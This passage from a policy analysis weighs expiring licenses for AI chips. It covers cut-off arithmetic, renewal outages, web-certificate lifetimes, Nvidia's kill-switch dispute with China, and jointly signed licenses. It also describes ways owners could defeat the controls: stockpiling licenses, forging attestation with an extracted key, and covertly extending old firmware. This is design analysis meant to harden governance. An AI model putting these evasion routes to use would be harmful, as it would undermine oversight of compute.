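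New keys also did not end illegal tokens. Mawson (2026), in *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*, reports that theft, meter tampering and a hacked vending system cost Eskom 6.6 billion rand. An attacker who can get valid tokens from the vending system doesn't need to tamper with the meter, just as an attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't need to tamper with the AI chip.

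Eskom's records also show how hard it can be to tell why a customer buys no electricity. Jacaranda FM's *Eskom extends meter update deadline for zero buyers* explains that these "zero buyers" include people who have switched to solar power and people taking electricity illegally. Others can't afford to buy any. Oxpeckers' *Connected, but still in the dark* describes homes near Johannesburg that official records list as electrified but where the lights are off.

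Chips also stop renewing for innocent reasons. Suppose that 5% of a million licensed chips go out of service each year, and that an attacker secretly unlocks another 10,000. The issuer would see 60,000 chips stop renewing, of which only one in six was unlocked. It couldn't reasonably accuse an owner just because one chip had stopped renewing.

Patterns in which chips stop renewing would be more informative. On those assumptions, about 4,200 chips would go out of service in an average month, scattered among many owners. If 2,400 chips from one data center in Malaysia stopped renewing in the same month, the issuer could send an inspector or ask the owner to show it the chips. It could also require owners to report broken chips and hand them over for destruction, which would leave fewer innocent explanations for a chip that stops renewing.

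The signal is most useful against smugglers. If they stop applying for licenses, the issuer can see that the requests have stopped, and if they continue, their chips may have to pass a location test. The signal is less useful against a lawful owner who has secretly unlocked chips in their approved location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on a chip's reports of its activity or its compliance with limits. But an owner who controlled the firmware and could forge those reports would keep sending them with the usual number of renewal requests, so the issuer would not see anything missing.

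## How long a license should last, and what renewal costs lawful owners

An issuer that stops renewing licenses has to wait for the existing ones to run out. A shorter license period reduces the wait, but it also gives lawful owners less time to fix a failed renewal before their chips stop.

### What chips can still do after a cut-off

Suppose 10,000 chips have 30-day licenses that run out on different days, and the issuer suddenly stops renewing them. Some chips have a day left and others almost a month. The average is 15 days, so the owner still has:

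10,000 × 15 = 150,000 chip-days

Over a five-year life, the same chips could provide 10,000 × 1,825 = 18.25 million chip-days, so about 0.8% of their working life remains available after the cut-off. Other license periods give:

| License period | Average time left | Chip-days left | Share of a five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 5,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 35,000 | 0.2% |
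| 30 days | 15 days | 150,000 | 0.8% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 450,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1,825,000 | 10% |

Even 0.8% could be too much. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 116,000 chip-days, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. The owner of 10,000 such chips could in principle train a similar model after the cut-off, although chips would keep dropping out during training. An issuer that wants to halt a dangerous training run should therefore consider the number of chip-days left, which grows with the number of chips, as well as the percentage.

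The calculation also assumes that the cut-off comes as a surprise. An owner who expected it could renew every license the day before and have almost 300,000 chip-days left.

### Saved licenses

Stockpiling can matter more than the license period. If a license lasts L days and the owner has saved k unused licenses for each chip, the average chip keeps running for:

L/2 + kL days

With five spare 30-day licenses, each chip would have 165 days left. Across the 10,000 chips, that is 1.65 million chip-days, or 9% of their working life.

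An owner could build up a stock of unused licenses without breaking any rule, by collecting licenses for a set amount of work while the chips sit idle. The issuer might also hand out several at once to reduce paperwork. Petrie's 2024 firmware design leaves the number of licenses per chip to the regulator, which must weigh the burden on owners against its ability to stop the chips in an emergency.

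Petrie's remedy is to require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before it gets more. The chip could sign a report with the number of the last license it used. If the issuer has granted license 14 and the chip has only reached license 9, five are outstanding and the issuer can refuse the next request. Allowing at most one spare license would limit the average to 15 + 30 = 45 days, or 450,000 chip-days. An owner who had extracted the chip's attestation key could still fake the proof.

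The nonces in Petrie's 2025 design prevent an owner from saving licenses for later, but the owner might still save up allowance on the chip. Each valid license adds to the block's allowance, and Petrie sets no maximum. An owner who requested a new license every hour could accumulate months of allowance on a chip that stayed switched on. A designer could prevent this by having the block reject any license that would raise its allowance above a fixed limit.

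### When renewal fails

Suppose the issuer's servers fail for three days, and each chip requests a new license only when its old one expires. With 30-day licenses, a tenth of the chips would stop before the servers came back. With weekly licenses, 43% would stop, and with daily licenses, all of them would stop within the first day. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a million idle chips would cost their owners $48 million a day.

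The loss could be large even if few chips stopped. A training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that wait for one another's results, so one unlicensed chip can hold up the rest until the operator replaces it.

Chips could renew early to avoid this. If they renewed a 30-day license after 15 days, they would have at least 15 days left when a failure began, so a three-day failure would stop none of them. But the average time left would rise from 15 days to 22.5, so an owner of 10,000 chips whom the issuer wanted to stop would have 225,000 chip-days left after a cut-off instead of 150,000. Windows volume activation lasts 180 days and tries to renew every week. On those terms, the same owner would have about 1.8 million chip-days.

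Failed renewals have disabled lawful products several times. Mozilla signs add-ons for its Firefox browser so that Firefox can reject malicious ones. In May 2019 it accidentally let a certificate behind those signatures expire. Firefox rechecked the signatures about once a day, so over the next 24 hours it disabled nearly all add-ons for users worldwide. They included NoScript, which protects users of the privacy-focused Tor Browser. Mozilla began sending a replacement certificate in about nine hours, but it took several more hours to reach most users. Some had turned off the channel Mozilla used for the repair and had to wait for a new version of the browser.

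In March 2018 an expired certificate stopped Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets from working. Oculus released a fix within about a day, but the expired certificate had also broken automatic updates, so customers had to install it manually. Some got their headsets working sooner by setting their computers' clocks back. An AI chip that did nothing without a license could have the same problem with updates. If the fault were in the license check, the owner would need a way to install corrected firmware on an unlicensed chip. Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would help.

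In April 2008, Microsoft announced that it would shut down the license servers for MSN Music, its closed online music store, that August. Songs would keep playing on computers that customers had already authorized, but they could not authorize a new computer or renew permission after changing their operating system. After complaints, Microsoft agreed to run the servers until at least the end of 2011. If the licenses had been the expiring kind, every song would have stopped playing within one license period of the shutdown. An issuer of chip licenses would need to keep signing them for as long as the chips were useful, or grant a final license with no limit when it stopped.

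Petrie's precautions (licenses that last for days, backup channels and backup keys) address other kinds of failure. They would not have helped Mozilla or Oculus, which overlooked a certificate that rarely needed renewal, or the customers of MSN Music, whose issuer chose to stop issuing licenses. Renewing early and often would protect better against an overlooked date, with an alarm that goes off if a renewal fails while the chip's license still has days left.

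Flaws in the security blocks could also stop lawful use. Petrie acknowledges this risk and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control it, but the large number of blocks makes that harder. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and every block had to work, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail.

### Why websites moved to shorter certificates

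Web certificates are the best-studied case of choosing between expiry and revocation. A web certificate is a signed file that links a site's name to its public key, so that a browser can tell the real site from an impostor. If someone steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, but the revocation has no effect until it reaches the browser.

Browsers can check with a server whether a certificate is still valid. If no answer arrives, they usually accept the certificate, a policy called soft fail. An attacker with enough control of the network to impersonate the site can often block the answer too. *F-PKI* (2021), a paper on web security, repeats the security engineer Adam Langley's comparison of soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A browser could refuse to connect without an answer, but then the failure of one revocation server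 could make many legitimate sites unreachable.

Some browser makers gave up on these online checks and instead sent out short lists of emergency revocations with software updates, as *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) describes. Issuers and browser makers also negotiated shorter certificate lifetimes to reduce the harm from revoked or wrongly issued certificates, according to *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020).

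The largest cut so far came in April 2025, when the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for the change, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation depends on several parties, who do not always act even when the rules require revocation within 24 hours. It calls browsers' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

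According to the security researcher Scott Helme, the maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The certificate issuer DigiCert confirms in *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* that the first reduction has taken effect. If a thief steals a key at a random moment, its certificate will have an average of 23.5 days left under the 47-day limit, compared with 199 under the old 398-day limit.

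The nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt offers a much shorter certificate, which lasts about six days. The forum had already created a category of short-lived certificates that issuers don't have to revoke. The limit for these was first ten days and later seven.

A 47-day certificate needs at least eight renewals a year, and a six-day one needs about 60, which few people would want to do by hand. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lifespan reduction for TLS certificates* recommends that staff who still renew manually switch to ACME, a protocol that lets a server request and install certificates automatically. The forum expects shorter lifetimes to encourage more reliable automation, which might prevent failures like those at Mozilla and Oculus.

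License expiry is attractive because a chip stops if the issuer does nothing. Automatic renewal removes this advantage, since the chip then keeps running unless someone intervenes. The forum partly dealt with this problem by also cutting how long issuers can rely on an old check that the customer controls the website's name, from 398 days to 10. The equivalent for chips would be an expiry date on the last inspection or location test, after which the server could no longer renew the license automatically.

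Experience with web certificates supports using expiry where a revocation message might not arrive. It is weaker evidence that expiry would work against hostile owners. A browser checks certificates to protect its user, who has no reason to disable the check, but the owner of a governed chip may have a strong reason to disable its license check.

### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

A government that could disable chips abroad by withholding licenses would have power over other countries' companies, hospitals and armed forces. Suspicion of such power was already causing trouble in 2025.

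On July 31 of that year, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China under US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that US experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

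There were American proposals to disable chips, even if the shutdown feature itself did not exist. Earlier in 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would have regulators write rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in a blog post within a week of the summons, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

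Parts of Nvidia's argument apply poorly to an expiring license. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but an issuer could publish the whole design, and an owner would know about the license from the first renewal. An expiring license also has no "off" command for hackers to send. Nvidia mentions GPUs in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but a rule limited to data-center AI chips could exempt them.

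The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure is much stronger. An attacker who shut down the issuer's service, or a government that ordered it to stop, could disable every chip that depended on the service once its license expired. Owners would have until then to respond, perhaps a few days or weeks, but they could do little if the issuer itself had decided to cut them off.

Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting officials decrypt them. Its history supports the critics of DRM at least as well as it supports Nvidia. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip protected the data that officials needed with a 16-bit checksum, so by trying about 65,000 possibilities, a user could find a false version that another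 chip would accept.

Nvidia has since accepted closer tracking, but not an off switch. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the company would require foreign cloud providers to use its monitoring tool and would apply new US rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

### One country's power over another's chips

Ansari considers sovereignty the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical problem. Most countries already depend on foreign computing. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governing AI will probably require an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy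 Agency's.

An expiring license would change little for a country that rents its computing from an American cloud company, since the company can already close the account. A country that bought its own chips to avoid that dependence would lose much of the independence it had paid for. It might still accept a license if the alternative was no chips at all. Petrie suggests that licensing could allow sales that export controls would otherwise prohibit. That bargain could be hard to reach with China, whose regulator was suspicious even of the H20, a chip that Nvidia said had no off switch.

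Several governments could share control by signing licenses jointly, which would also protect against the theft of one key. If a license needs k signatures out of n, any n − k + 1 governments can stop a chip by refusing to sign. The table shows the options for three governments. The last column is based on each government being unable to sign 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop it | Chance that a renewal fails |
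|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Any one government | All three together | 0.0001% |
| Any two | Any two | Any two | 0.03% |
| All three | All three together | Any one government | 3% |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips accept a license from any one of a group of major states. No state could then disable another's chips unless the whole group agreed. This answers the sovereignty objection well, but it makes the license much less useful against smuggling, because China, if it were one of the signers, could license every smuggled chip that reached it.

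If every signature is required instead, any government could stop everyone's chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie see a possible benefit for countries that are behind in AI, which could use this threat to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. But a government might also use the threat to extract unrelated concessions.

They see a worse danger if one government has secretly learned to unlock its own chips. It could refuse to sign new licenses, wait for everyone else's to expire and keep its own chips running. Expiry would then increase the advantage it gained by unlocking them.

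Their plan for flexHEG, the design with a separate security processor, is meant to avoid such a deadlock. All the participating governments would have to sign new firmware, which might last one month at first and three months once it had proved reliable. If they couldn't agree on a new version, fewer of them could extend the old one, perhaps a majority or even just one.

Easy extensions create an opportunity to cheat. After governments agree on stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old firmware for some of its data centers, and the chips there could not detect that a newer version exists. Other governments could demand attestation from every chip, but the cheater could claim that the missing ones had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions, but they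 leave the details to further research. Ansari likewise finds that nobody has built a prototype of joint control over training runs or settled what should happen when a signer does not respond.

Joint signatures also don't protect against a hidden off switch in the chip. If two rival blocs don't trust each other's hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest sending all the chip's data through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A secret command known to one bloc then couldn't unlock the chip, because the other bloc's processor would not obey it. Either processor could still stop the chip by producing a wrong answer, so this arrangement protects much better against secret use than against sabotage. In their example, it raises security costs from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.
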